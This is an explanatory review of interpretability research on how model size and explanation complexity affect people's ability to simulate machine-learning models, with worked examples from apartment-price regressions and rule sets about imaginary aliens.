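# How model size and explanation complexity affect people's ability to simulate a model

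## What it means to simulate a model, and what can make one large

A machine-learning model is a procedure, fitted to data, that turns inputs into an output, such as the details of an apartment into a price or a patient's symptoms into a treatment. Simulating a model means working out its output for a given input without running it. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defence attorney whose client has received a risk score from a model. The attorney may want to check that the score follows from the client's details, and to argue about how much a small change in those details would change it. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) points out that a person who can follow the calculation can also use their own knowledge to catch a prediction that rests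 on an irrelevant feature.

Most of the research starts from Lipton's definition of simulatability in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Under this definition, a person fully understands a model if they can take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and adds that the mental load of tracing a path through the model limits simulatability.

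### Three models worked by hand

A linear regression multiplies each input feature by a number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. Suppose a model prices apartments at $100,000, plus $300,000 for each bathroom, plus $1,000 for each square foot. For an apartment with one bathroom and 700 square feet, the price is $100,000 + $300,000 + $700,000, or $1,100,000, which takes two multiplications and two additions to compute.

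A decision set is a collection of independent if-then rules. Here is an invented one for choosing a treatment:

- If coughing and feverish, then antibiotics.
- If hoarse or sneezing, then lozenges.
- If dizzy and tired, then vitamins.

Suppose a patient is coughing, dizzy and tired. The antibiotics rule does not apply because the patient has no fever. The lozenges rule does not apply because the patient has neither of its symptoms. Both conditions of the vitamins rule hold, so the output is vitamins.

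A decision tree is a branching series of tests in which each result determines the next test. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 24 students to think aloud while predicting how an AI system would classify either wines by quality or mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The researchers labelled the classes only "Type 1" and "Type 2", to limit the influence of what the students already knew. One student reading a tree for wines noted that the alcohol value was 13, above the threshold of 11, that the vinegar taint was below 0.56, and that the sulphates were at 0.77, above 0.5, which led to Type 2. If every other branch of a tree containing this path ended immediately in Type 1, the student's wine would go through three tests, but a wine with an alcohol value of 9 would be classified as Type 1 after one.

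People do not always carry out the steps as written. The same study gave students a table of weights to multiply by the input values and add up, where only the sign of the total mattered. Some students rounded heavily and ignored the small terms. Others skipped the multiplication and looked at whether each weight was positive or negative and whether the value seemed high. These shortcuts work well enough when the total is far from zero, but one student found it hard to decide when the total was close to zero.

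### The model and its explanation

The models in the three worked examples are transparent, meaning that the reader can see the whole model. With a black-box model, people see the inputs and outputs but not the calculation between them, so they can only guess at new outputs from past ones. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested both kinds of presentation with a regression model of apartment prices, and called the version with visible coefficients "clear".

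An explanation is anything offered to help a person understand a model, and it can be something other than the model itself. The wine grades came from a small neural network, a model built from layers of weighted sums, which graded 85.0% of its test wines correctly. The students saw only a simpler stand-in for the network, either a tree or a set of weights. Each wine therefore had three answers, which were the network's output, the stand-in's output and the student's guess. A student could follow the tree correctly and still not match the network's output, because the tree's output was different. To interpret an accuracy figure from such a study, a reader needs to know whether the network's output or the stand-in's counted as correct.

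A model is its own explanation when the rules shown to people are the rules that produce its output. A decision set can be either a model or an explanation, since a developer can train one to make the predictions or fit one to imitate a neural network around particular inputs. Lage and colleagues wrote their decision sets by hand for the experiments. Their conference paper calls them models, while their technical report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), calls them explanations, but participants trace the rules in the same way whichever name is used.

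Even a fully visible model can have an explanation shorter than its calculation. *No silver bullet*, a 2023 paper on models of this kind, treats the explanation of one prediction as a set of feature values that guarantees the output, none of which can be dropped. For example, a wine with alcohol at 13 and vinegar taint at 0.8 goes through two tests in the small tree, alcohol and then taint, and ends in Type 1. But a taint of 0.8 leads to Type 1 whatever the alcohol, so the taint alone explains the result.

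Some researchers now use simulation mainly to grade explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) treats an explanation as useful to the extent that it helps someone predict the model's outputs on new inputs. This test can apply to explanations that nobody could run as a model, such as written justifications or scores for how much each word contributed to a prediction. The test evaluates the explanation, and the model may be far too large for anyone to step through.

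### Questions and measures

Experimenters mostly ask three types of question, which go back to a 2017 proposal by the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. The treatment rules illustrate all three. In a simulation question, participants see the patient's symptoms (coughing, dizzy, tired) and give the model's output. In a verification question, they also see a proposed output, say antibiotics, and judge whether it matches the model's, which here it does not. In a counterfactual question, they judge whether a change to one input would change the output. If "feverish" replaces "tired", the vitamins rule no longer applies, the antibiotics rule does, and the answer is yes.

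The term "counterfactual" also covers other tasks, which vary in difficulty. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked people to find a change that would flip the output, which requires reasoning backwards from the answer. *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (2019) describes the 2017 proposal as asking people to identify what must change in an explanation to make it correct for a given input. Slack and colleagues gave people the changed input and asked for the new output, which they called a "what if" question. A person's score on one of these tasks is weak evidence of how they would do on another.

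For outputs that fall into categories, the natural measure is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Accuracy has to be compared with chance, since a coin toss gets half of all yes-or-no questions right on average. For numerical outputs, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used simulation error, |m − u|, where m is the model's output and u is the person's guess at it. Someone who guesses $1,000,000 for the one-bathroom apartment has a simulation error of $100,000. A separate measure, deviation, is the distance between the model's output and the person's own opinion of what the apartment is worth.

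Response time is the time between the question appearing and the person submitting an answer. Lage and colleagues analysed it for correct answers only, and subtracted each participant's average so that slow readers would not distort the comparison. They also asked participants to rate how hard the model was to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard), before telling them whether they had answered correctly. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that the field has no standard protocol. That study used the rate of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. Effects from different experiments are therefore seldom on the same scale.

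### Kinds of size

"Larger" can mean several things, and the experiments vary them separately.

| Kind of size | What it counts | In the worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Inputs that enter the calculation | 2 in the regression, 3 in the tree |
| Rules | Lines in a decision set | 3 |
| Terms per rule | Conditions or outcomes within one rule | 2 conditions and 1 outcome in each |
| Intermediate concepts | Ideas built from several inputs, which Lage and colleagues call cognitive chunks | None, but "has a cold" could stand for "hoarse or sneezing" |
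| Repeated terms | Times the same input appears across the rules | 1 for every symptom |
| Depth | Tests between the top of a tree and an answer | 1 to 3 |
| Operations | Arithmetic steps and true-or-false checks for one input | 4 in the regression |

Some of these describe the whole model and others the work for a single input, and the two can differ greatly. The wine with an alcohol value of 9 takes one test in a tree that contains three, and it would still take one if the vinegar-taint branch had a hundred more tests below it. Lipton noted that the number of nodes in a tree can grow much faster than the length of the path from top to bottom. A tree that branches fully at every level has 1,023 tests in ten levels, but a reader passes through only ten of them. Lipton suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes, one tied to the total size of a model and one to the computation behind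 a single prediction. The work also varies between inputs to the same tree. In an example from Slack and colleagues, one input requires 17 operations and another requires 32.

In regression, by contrast, each extra feature adds a multiplication and an addition for every input, so size and work rise together. Decision sets are harder to place because a reader can scan for the patient's symptoms and skip the lines that mention none of them. The work therefore depends on how often those symptoms appear as well as on the number of lines.

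The usual measures of size mostly describe the whole model, not what a reader must follow for a single input. A catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists depth, nodes and leaves for trees, and the number of rules or of conditions per rule for rule systems. It also lists file size in bytes, which applies to any model. *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* comes closer to what a reader faces by counting the attributes needed to explain how a tree classifies its examples. This count can be smaller than the number of tests, because a path may test the same attribute more than once. One of the wine students recalled a path that tested alcohol twice.

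### Speed, accuracy and reasonable time

A person simulating a harder model can slow down, make more mistakes, or do both. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes people as gathering evidence until they have enough to commit to an answer. People can adjust how much evidence they require, and requiring more makes them slower but more accurate. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy tradeoff. Average time or accuracy measured at one threshold therefore reflects both the difficulty of the task and how cautious people are.

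Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. Some kinds of added complexity clearly lengthened response times, but none had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, so the accuracy figures alone would have suggested that complexity had no effect. In the team's pilot studies, participants under time limits guessed as the clock ran down, and accuracy fell sharply. The researchers expect that a time limit would turn their effects on time into effects on accuracy. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) also reports that time pressure changed the results. Without it, sparse explanations (those that need few operations) and faithful ones (those that track the model closely) worked equally well for simulation, but under time pressure the sparse ones worked better.

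A study of simulation should report response time and accuracy side by side, even if it also combines them into one score. A popular combined score divides average response time by the share of correct answers, so 40 seconds at 80% and 45 seconds at 90% both score 50. In *Telephone Games*, Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk (2026) traced this formula to a textbook passage that had used it only as an illustration. They also cite tests on simulated data in which the score mostly followed response time and differed between conditions that varied only in caution. Other combined scores do better than this one.

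Lipton's definition also requires that the simulation take a "reasonable" amount of time. Without that limit, a patient person with a calculator could simulate almost anything. Suppose that each feature of a regression takes ten seconds to multiply and add. Two features take twenty seconds, and five hundred take over eighty minutes, with a chance of error at every step. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human capacity is limited enough for the disagreement to span only several orders of magnitude. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule systems or decision trees are interpretable by nature, since a big enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lage and colleagues similarly compare a decision set with 5 rules to one with 5,000. Neither paper gives the size at which a person can no longer follow a model.

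## The number of features in a linear model

A regression with more features takes more arithmetic, so it should be harder to simulate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this on nearly 1,600 people in their apartment-price study, posted in 2018 and published in 2021. They preregistered the prediction that people would be best at simulating a model with few features and visible coefficients.

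### The design

The researchers described apartments sold on the Upper West Side of New York between 2013 and 2015 using eight features: square footage, number of bathrooms, number of bedrooms, total rooms, maintenance fee, days on the market, distance from the subway and distance from a school. One regression used the two most predictive features, bathrooms and square footage, and another used all eight. Four groups of participants each saw one of these models, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. A fifth group estimated sale prices without a model, so the simulation results don't include it.

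The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to groups of about 250. Each participant earned a flat $2.50, with no extra pay for careful arithmetic. Those with a model had to correctly answer a question about how many features it used before they could begin.

In the training phase, participants saw the model's price for each of ten apartments, estimated what the apartment had sold for, and then learned the actual sale price. Participants with a hidden model had to infer how it set prices from these examples, without confusing its prices with the sale prices. Two of the apartments were almost identical studios of 540 square feet. The model priced both at $600,000, but one had sold for $455,000 and the other for $795,000.

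The test phase had twelve new apartments. For each one, participants guessed what price the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. Because they saw the prediction each time, they could keep learning about the model during the test. The researchers gave the last two apartments strange layouts to find out whether people notice a model's mistakes. The simulation results cover only the first ten apartments.

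If the two models had produced different prices, one group might have done better because its prices were easier to guess. To prevent this, the researchers gave the eight-feature model the same intercept (the fixed amount in the sum) and the same bathroom and square-footage coefficients as the two-feature model, and fitted only the other six coefficients. They rounded the models' prices to the nearest $100,000 and chose typical apartments for which the two rounded prices agreed. The models were also about equally accurate, each explaining 82% of the variance in sale prices. Everyone therefore saw the same apartments, the same eight values for each and the same model prices, and only the presentation of the model differed.

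### One apartment under both models

The two-feature model multiplies the number of bathrooms by $350,000, multiplies the square footage by $1,000, adds the results and subtracts $260,000. For one test apartment, with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the model predicts $350,000 + $925,000 − $260,000 = $1,015,000, which participants saw as $1,000,000.

Calculating the model's prediction takes four easy operations. Multiplying by 1,000 only adds three zeros, and seven of the ten typical test apartments had one bathroom, so for those the model predicts a price of $90,000 plus $1,000 per square foot.

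The eight-feature model adds six more terms. Their coefficients can be worked out from the prices that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published for every apartment. For the same apartment, the full calculation is:

| Feature | Value | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 1 | +$350,000 | +$350,000 |
| Square footage | 925 | +$1,000 | +$925,000 |
| Bedrooms | 1 | +$90,000 | +$90,000 |
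| Total rooms | 3 | −$25,000 | −$75,000 |
| Days on the market | 80 | −$200 | −$16,000 |
| Maintenance fee | $954 | −$110 per dollar | −$104,940 |
| Distance from the subway | 0.173 miles | +$100,000 per mile | +$17,300 |
| Distance from a school | 0.312 miles | +$100,000 per mile | +$31,200 |
| Intercept | | | −$260,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$957,560** |

This also rounds to $1,000,000, but calculating it takes 16 operations. Together, the six extra terms lower the price by only $57,440, because the larger ones mostly cancel out. Across the ten typical test apartments, their combined effect on the price was never more than $75,400. Participants who saw all eight coefficients could have ignored these six and still reached the right rounded price every time, but they had no way of knowing this in advance.

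Doing part of the extra work could be worse than doing none of it. A person who included every term except the maintenance fee would get $1,062,500, which rounds to $1,100,000. So would a person who added $25,000 for each room instead of subtracting it. The coefficients are also a poor guide to which terms can safely be left out. The maintenance fee has a coefficient of 110 but takes more than $100,000 off the price, while the subway coefficient of $100,000 per mile adds $17,300. Some of the students who classified wines and mushrooms for Bin Rawshan and colleagues ignored the small terms in a sum. That shortcut would fail here for anyone who judged a term's size by its coefficient alone.

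### Simulation errors in dollars

The table gives the average simulation error in each group, from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

| Model shown | Experiment 1, New York prices | Experiment 2, prices divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $12,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $20,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $22,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $26,000 |

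In the first experiment, people who could see the two-feature model's coefficients tried to guess the price it would predict, and were off by about 11% of the average sale price ($1.2 million). People who could see the eight-feature model's coefficients were off by about 22%. The registered test compared the visible two-feature group with the other three groups that had a model, and gave t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001. A t statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in that difference. The difference here was about 12 standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

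Even the best group missed by an average of $132,000. A participant who carried out the full two-feature calculation would have missed the rounded price by at most $40,000 on any of the ten apartments, so at least some people were estimating by eye or making mistakes, although the calculation took only four steps.

New York's high prices might confuse people from elsewhere, so for the second experiment the researchers divided prices and maintenance fees by ten, to bring them close to typical US levels, and adjusted the coefficients to match. They recruited 750 new participants. The group that could see the coefficients of a two-feature model again had the smallest errors (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001). As a share of the average price, errors barely changed from the first experiment, at 10% for two visible coefficients and 22% for eight.

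### When visible coefficients help

With two features, showing the coefficients cut the average error in the first experiment by more than a third, from $206,000 to $132,000. With eight features, it did not reduce the error, which averaged $261,000 for people who saw the coefficients and $239,000 for people who didn't. The preprint by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues includes a direct test of this interaction, meaning that the effect of showing the coefficients depends on the number of features. The interaction was strong in both experiments (F = 41.48 in the first and 43.14 in the second, p < 0.001 in each).

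Going from two features to eight raised the error by $129,000 when the coefficients were visible, but by only $33,000 when they were hidden. This makes sense if people with a hidden model compared each apartment with ones they had already seen instead of doing a sum. One test apartment had two bedrooms, one bathroom and 1,080 square feet. A training apartment had the same number of bedrooms and bathrooms and 1,150 square feet, and the model priced both at $1,200,000. Anyone who remembered the training apartment could guess the price of the test apartment, however many features the model used. People with the hidden two-feature model may still have done better than those with the hidden eight-feature model because they knew that only two features mattered when judging which apartments were alike.

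The evidence that showing eight coefficients made the model harder to simulate is less certain. After seeing the results, the researchers compared the visible eight-feature group with the average of the other three groups that had a model. The visible eight-feature group made larger errors in both experiments (t(994) = 7.96 and t(594) = 7.23). But that average includes the visible two-feature group, which did much better than any other group. The comparison could therefore have produced large t-values even if the eight-feature model had been equally hard to simulate with its coefficients visible or hidden.

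The two eight-feature groups, which give the direct comparison, differed by $22,000 in the first experiment and $4,000 in the second. These gaps are about two and three standard errors, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and t statistics. This suggests a real but modest harm, though nobody planned the comparison in advance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have released their data and code, so anyone can run the exact test. The evidence that visible coefficients stopped helping at eight features is much stronger than the evidence that they made people worse.

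The researchers suspect that any harm came from information overload, in which a crowded display draws attention away from the details of the apartment. They distinguish this from the load that a long sum places on working memory. People may also have started the sum and then given up or made a mistake, ending further from the answer than if they had guessed from similar apartments. The experiments did not track how people arrived at their guesses, so they cannot distinguish information overload from failed attempts at the sum.

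### Coefficients people used without being asked

A small pilot suggests that people can remember a short model when it is no longer in view. The researchers ran the pilot while preparing a third experiment, on how far people revise an estimate after getting advice. For each apartment, participants estimated the price before the model appeared, then saw the model and the price it predicted, and revised their estimate.

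People with the visible two-feature model gave first estimates closer to the model's price than the other groups did (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected similar first estimates in every group, since nobody had yet seen the model's price for that apartment. They suspect that participants with the visible two-feature model had learned its rates of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot from earlier apartments and were applying them to new ones.

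Participants in the pilot gave their own estimates of the apartment's value rather than simulating the model, which makes the result more striking but also harder to interpret. They may have known both coefficients, or they may have learned only a rough rule, such as a thousand dollars per square foot, which would bring most estimates close to the model's. The researchers did not ask them to state the coefficients. In the main experiment, the researchers needed first estimates that the model had not influenced, so they collected all twelve before introducing it.

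### How much of the effect is feature count

The experiments compared only models with two and eight visible features, so they don't establish that every reduction in features makes a model easier to simulate. The average error might grow by about $21,500 with each visible feature from the third to the eighth. It might also stay low up to four or five features and then jump, once the sum becomes too long for most people to bother with. The results are therefore of little help to a designer choosing between three features and five.

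The six added features also required harder arithmetic than the first two. Multiplying 954 by 110 is harder than multiplying 925 by 1,000, and the distances involve decimals. Six yes-or-no features worth $10,000 each would have added just as many terms to the sum but been far easier to calculate. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the kind of arithmetic rather than the number of features.

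Some coefficients in the larger model also have unexpected signs, while those in the two-feature model do not. Most people would expect more rooms to raise the price, but the coefficient for total rooms is negative. This is because apartments with more rooms tend to have more bedrooms and bathrooms, which the model already counts. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that participants may have found this confusing or taken it for an error. The coefficient for distance from the subway is positive, so the model predicts a higher price the further an apartment is from a station. Someone who relied on common sense for the direction of each effect would get both wrong.

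The display probably also made the two-feature model harder to simulate. Every group saw all eight values, so people with the two-feature model had to pick out the two it used and ignore six others that looked relevant. Showing only those two might have made the task even easier, in which case the experiments understate the advantage of a small model. The researchers had a good reason to show all eight, because this kept the information about each apartment the same for everyone.

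The study shows that laypeople doing a short task for a flat fee find a visible linear model of two easy terms much easier to simulate than one that adds six awkward terms. The researchers note that their findings could differ for other kinds of users or models. A mortgage analyst with a calculator, for example, might handle eight terms without trouble.

### Later work on additive models

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tested three model sizes but measured reading time, not simulation error. They used generalized additive models, which add up one contribution per feature, as a regression does, but allow each contribution to follow a curve. A line graph shows each curved contribution. A straight-line contribution can appear as its own line graph or as one bar in a shared chart.

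In the part of the study that measured reading time, 305 people each saw one of 27 versions of a house-price model with 4, 8 or 12 features. They could study the charts for as long as they liked, knowing that the charts would disappear before the first questions. People studied longer when there were more features. In the fitted equation, each feature shown as a bar added 0.048 to the logarithm of the time. If this is the natural logarithm, each bar increased the time by about 5%, and twelve bars took nearly 50% longer than four. A straight-line feature with its own line graph added 0.071, or about 7%. Study time therefore depended on how the researchers drew the features as well as on how many there were.

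These figures do not show where a model becomes too long. The equation assumes that every added bar has the same percentage effect, so it cannot show a sudden jump between 4 features and 12. The participants were also unusually good at reading charts, since only 305 of the 1,318 people who tried the survey passed the screening. And memorising a set of charts is a different task from adding up their contributions for a particular house.

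Abdul and colleagues also asked how much the predicted price would change if one feature went from one value to another. The number of features should matter much less for these questions than for simulating the whole model, because changing one input in an additive model changes only that input's term. Adding 100 square feet to the New York apartment raises its predicted price by $100,000 before rounding, whether the model has two features or eight, and the reader needs only one coefficient to calculate this.

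Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, kept the number of features at four and varied the number of coefficients. They explained a random forest, a model that averages the outputs of many decision trees, which predicted house prices in King County. They didn't use the New York data because a plain linear model already predicted those prices well. One version of their explanation used a single set of coefficients for every house. Another used one set for houses under 2,500 square feet and a second set for larger ones, so that a bathroom added about $16,000 to the predicted price of a smaller house and $57,000 to that of a larger one. With two sets, a reader has twice as many coefficients to learn, but the calculation for any one house has only one extra step, which is to check the house's size.

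The extra coefficients brought the explanation's prices closer to the forest's. In cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from its training, the single set's prices differed from the forest's by an average of $68,400, and the two sets' prices by $48,500. A person who calculated the single-set price perfectly would therefore still misjudge the forest's price by $68,400 on average. The New York experiments avoided this problem because their short and long models gave the same rounded prices.

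## Rules, terms and named concepts in decision sets

Readers of a decision set, unlike readers of a regression, can skip the parts that don't apply, so extra length doesn't necessarily mean much extra work. Lage and colleagues ran six experiments between July and December 2018 to measure how much extra time readers needed when a decision set had longer rules, added concepts or repeated terms.

### Rules about aliens

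The researchers told participants that a machine-learning system had studied a group of aliens. In the recipe setting, the system recommended foods based on an alien's circumstances, such as whether it was the weekend or the alien was laughing. In the clinical setting, it recommended drugs based on an alien's symptoms. Participants had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat or which drugs cure them, so they had to rely on the rules. Each question involved a different alien, to discourage participants from reusing earlier answers. The rules had the same logical structure in both settings, but the researchers wanted mistakes to seem merely unpleasant in the recipe setting and possibly fatal in the clinical one.

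They tested three kinds of complexity, each with its own experiment in each setting:

- **Size.** The set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and the output of each line had 2 or 5 terms.
- **Cognitive chunks.** The set used 1, 3 or 5 intermediate concepts. An explicit chunk has a line that defines and names it, and the other rules use the name. An implicit chunk has no name, so the rules spell out its definition wherever they need it.
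- **Repetition.** Each fact about the alien appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in a set of six lines.

Rule length in these experiments means the length of the output. The researchers did not vary the conditions because readers could scan them for the alien's features but had to read an output to the end. The size experiments therefore don't show how hard it is to follow a rule with ten conditions.

Each experiment had 150 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, 900 in all, and nobody took part in more than one. They earned $3 for a session that lasted 19 minutes on average. For every version of the rules, they answered one verification, one simulation and one counterfactual question, which made 18 questions in the size and chunk experiments. They first had to get all three practice questions right, and those who failed could try a second set of three. The analysis left out everyone who failed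 both sets and six people who spent more than five minutes on a single question, which left 367 people.

### One alien, three questions

The technical report by Lage and colleagues contains a two-line example that amounts to the following:

- If the alien is calm, or it is nodding and the weather is sunny, then spices, or vegetables and grains together.
- If the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or it is calm, then dairy or vegetables.

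Suppose the weather is sunny and the alien is nodding and grumpy. The first rule applies, because the alien is nodding and it is sunny. The second doesn't, because the alien is grumpy but it isn't raining. In a simulation question, a participant would tick the food categories that satisfy the alien. Either spices alone or vegetables with grains would be correct.

In a verification question, the proposed meal might contain one spice and one grain. The spice is enough to satisfy the first rule, so the answer is yes. An on-screen dictionary listed each food's category, so participants did not need to know, for example, that pasta counted as a grain.

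A counterfactual question might replace "sunny" with "rainy". The second rule, which calls for dairy or vegetables, would then apply instead of the first. The meal contains neither, so the alien's satisfaction would change. A participant has to work through the rules twice to answer. Across the six experiments, counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and verification questions took 4 to 16 seconds longer. Lage and colleagues infer that people answered both types of question by first simulating the rules and then making the extra comparison.

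### The cost in seconds

The researchers fitted a regression to the response times in each experiment to estimate how many seconds each additional line, term, chunk or repetition added. Multiplying each estimate by the range tested gives the following effects.

| Change | Clinical setting | Recipe setting | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 10 lines | +9.4 s | +8.1 s | Clinical only |
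| From 2 to 5 output terms | +7.1 s | +4.7 s | Clinical only |
| From 1 to 5 cognitive chunks | +24.2 s | +23.5 s | Both |
| Implicit chunks instead of explicit | −13.0 s | −7.9 s | Both |
| From 2 to 5 appearances of each fact | +5.7 s | +2.7 s | Neither |

A 19-minute session with 18 questions allows about a minute per question, including the tutorial, so 24 seconds is a large addition. The times cover only correct answers and pool the three question types. Each regression allows verification and counterfactual questions to take longer overall, but assumes that an extra line adds the same time for all three types and that the tenth line adds as much time as the third. Lage and colleagues found similar trends for each question type, but the 9 seconds for extra lines is an average over three tasks, only one of which is simulation.

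The researchers conclude that new concepts (chunks) matter most, then size, then repetition. However, the experiments added lines and chunks in different ways. In the size experiments, each fact about the alien appeared three times regardless of the set's length, so a longer set gave people more text to scan but no more mentions to check. In the chunk experiments, people needed every chunk to reach the answer. Each extra chunk therefore added a reasoning step and took about 6 seconds, while each extra line mostly added reading and took about 1 second. The gap might be much smaller in a set where every added line mattered to the answer.

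The last column of the table depends on a strict threshold. Lage and colleagues ran 66 tests and used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of tests, so an effect needed a p-value below about 0.0008. The number of lines met this threshold in the clinical setting (p = 0.00001) but not in the recipe setting (p = 0.003). The estimated extra time per line was similar, though (1.2 and 1.0 seconds), so there is little reason to think that length matters more in the clinical setting. In the text of both papers, the researchers describe the effects of lines and terms as significant only in the recipe setting, but by their printed p-values these effects are significant only in the clinical setting. Several other results have the same mismatch, which suggests that the labels for the two settings were swapped somewhere.

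The evidence on repetition is weaker than the ranking implies. In the clinical setting, a rough calculation from the published coefficient and p-value suggests that going from two appearances to five could make responses from 4 seconds faster to 15 seconds slower. The experiment was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of eight extra lines. This matters because Lage and colleagues suggest that developers, who have often trained decision sets to avoid overlapping rules, should worry more about length and new concepts.

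People's ratings of difficulty mostly followed their response times. On the five-point scale, going from one chunk to five raised the rating by 0.7 points in the clinical setting and 1.0 in the recipe setting, and going from two lines to ten raised it by 0.4 in both. The researchers warn that this agreement may be specific to Mechanical Turk, where finishing sooner means earning more per hour.

### Why accuracy showed no clear effect

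Lage and colleagues attribute the lack of any significant effect on accuracy to their instruction to put accuracy before speed. The screening probably also contributed. More than half the recruits failed the practice questions and were excluded, and they were the people most likely to make mistakes when the rules became complicated. The researchers designed the task with experts in mind and wanted to imitate trained users, but they ended up with people who were already good at following rules.

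Accuracy could still fall when a task was hard enough. In the clinical setting of the size experiments, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about a quarter as high for counterfactual questions as for simulation questions. In the recipe setting, they were less than a fifth as high.

Longer outputs may also have caused mistakes. Going from two output terms to five lowered the odds of a correct answer by about a third in the clinical setting (p = 0.011) and by 30% in the recipe setting (p = 0.077), but neither effect is significant after correcting for 66 tests. The estimated effect of the number of lines is close to zero in both settings.

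### The earlier study of verification

Six of the seven researchers had already run similar experiments with only verification questions. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people for *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* and analysed data from 452 of them. They used the same two alien settings and nearly the same levels of complexity.

Some results are close to those of 2019. Going from two output terms to five added 4 to 5 seconds, and implicit chunks cut 15 seconds in the recipe setting and 12 in the clinical one. But the effect of the number of lines was about three times as large as in the later study. Going from two lines to ten added 30 seconds in the recipe setting and 26 in the clinical one. Going from one chunk to five added 34 and 18 seconds, so in the clinical setting the extra lines slowed people more than the extra chunks did.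 The ranking that Lage and colleagues found in 2019 therefore does not hold in all of their team's work.

The difference in tasks may explain part of this. A person checking a proposed meal can search the outputs for those foods as well as the conditions for the alien's features, and a longer set has more outputs to search. The construction of the rules may also matter. If the facts about the alien appeared more often in the longer 2018 sets, people would have had more lines to stop at. In the 2019 sets, the facts always appeared three times, so longer sets did not add such lines.

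Repeating terms also had a clearer effect in 2018. Each extra appearance added 2.4 seconds in the recipe setting, which was significant after correction, and 2.1 seconds in the clinical setting, which was not. At that rate, going from one appearance to five would add about 9 seconds. Together, the two studies suggest that repeated terms slow people down a little, and that the later experiments were too small to detect this reliably.

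The 2018 study did find significant effects on accuracy. In the clinical setting, people made more mistakes as the number of lines grew, but fewer as the number of chunks grew. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of difficulty make people think more slowly and carefully, but they did not test this.

### Why naming a concept slowed people down

In all four chunk experiments, two in each study, people were 8 to 15 seconds slower when the concepts had names. The researchers had expected these explicit chunks to help. They drew on a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, who argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but that one item can stand for several smaller ones. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. A named concept might similarly let a reader think of one thing instead of a list of conditions.

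The 2018 study contains an example in which "windy" means "checking the news or coughing". A simplified version with an explicit chunk has two lines:

- If checking the news or coughing, then windy.
- If weekend and windy, then fruit and grains.

With an implicit chunk, it has one:

- If weekend, and checking the news or coughing, then fruit and grains.

Suppose it is the weekend and the alien is coughing. With the explicit version, a reader finds "coughing" in the definition, remembers "windy", searches for "windy" in the rules, and then checks for the weekend. With the implicit version, the reader finds "coughing" and checks for the weekend in the same line. One explanation Lage and colleagues offer is that people may prefer to find the answer in one long line instead of two short ones. They also suggest that the added definitions made the set harder to scan.

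Explicit chunks always lengthened the list, since every set had four rules plus a line for each definition. Sets had one, three or five chunks, so the average was three extra lines. At the time per line that the team measured in 2019, three lines would add 3 to 4 seconds, well short of the 8 to 13 seconds that explicit chunks added in that study. At the longer time per line measured in 2018, they would add 10 or 11 seconds, most of the 12 to 15 seconds that explicit chunks added that year. How much of the effect is due to length alone therefore depends on which study's estimate is more accurate.

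Another possibility is that people with implicit chunks answered faster because they were less careful. In 2019, their odds of a correct answer were 22% lower in the clinical setting and 16% lower in the recipe setting, though neither difference was significant. In 2018, however, their accuracy was very slightly higher, so carelessness probably does not explain the whole effect. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, which surveys how people misread rules, suggests that the findings on chunks may instead reflect fluency, the ease with which people process information, but it does not test this idea.

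The names were also poorly chosen. CIA is a useful chunk because people already know what it means, but "windy" normally has nothing to do with coughing. Each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, so naming it avoided little repetition and added a definition. Lage and colleagues proposed testing more familiar concepts and concepts that appear more often in the rules.

### Helper concepts in family relations

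An April 2016 experiment comes close to testing the value of frequent use. In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues gave 78 cognitive science students short logic programs that defined family relations. In a logic program, a predicate is a named relation, such as "father". Some learning systems invent extra predicates to shorten their rules, and the researchers tested whether these helped human readers.

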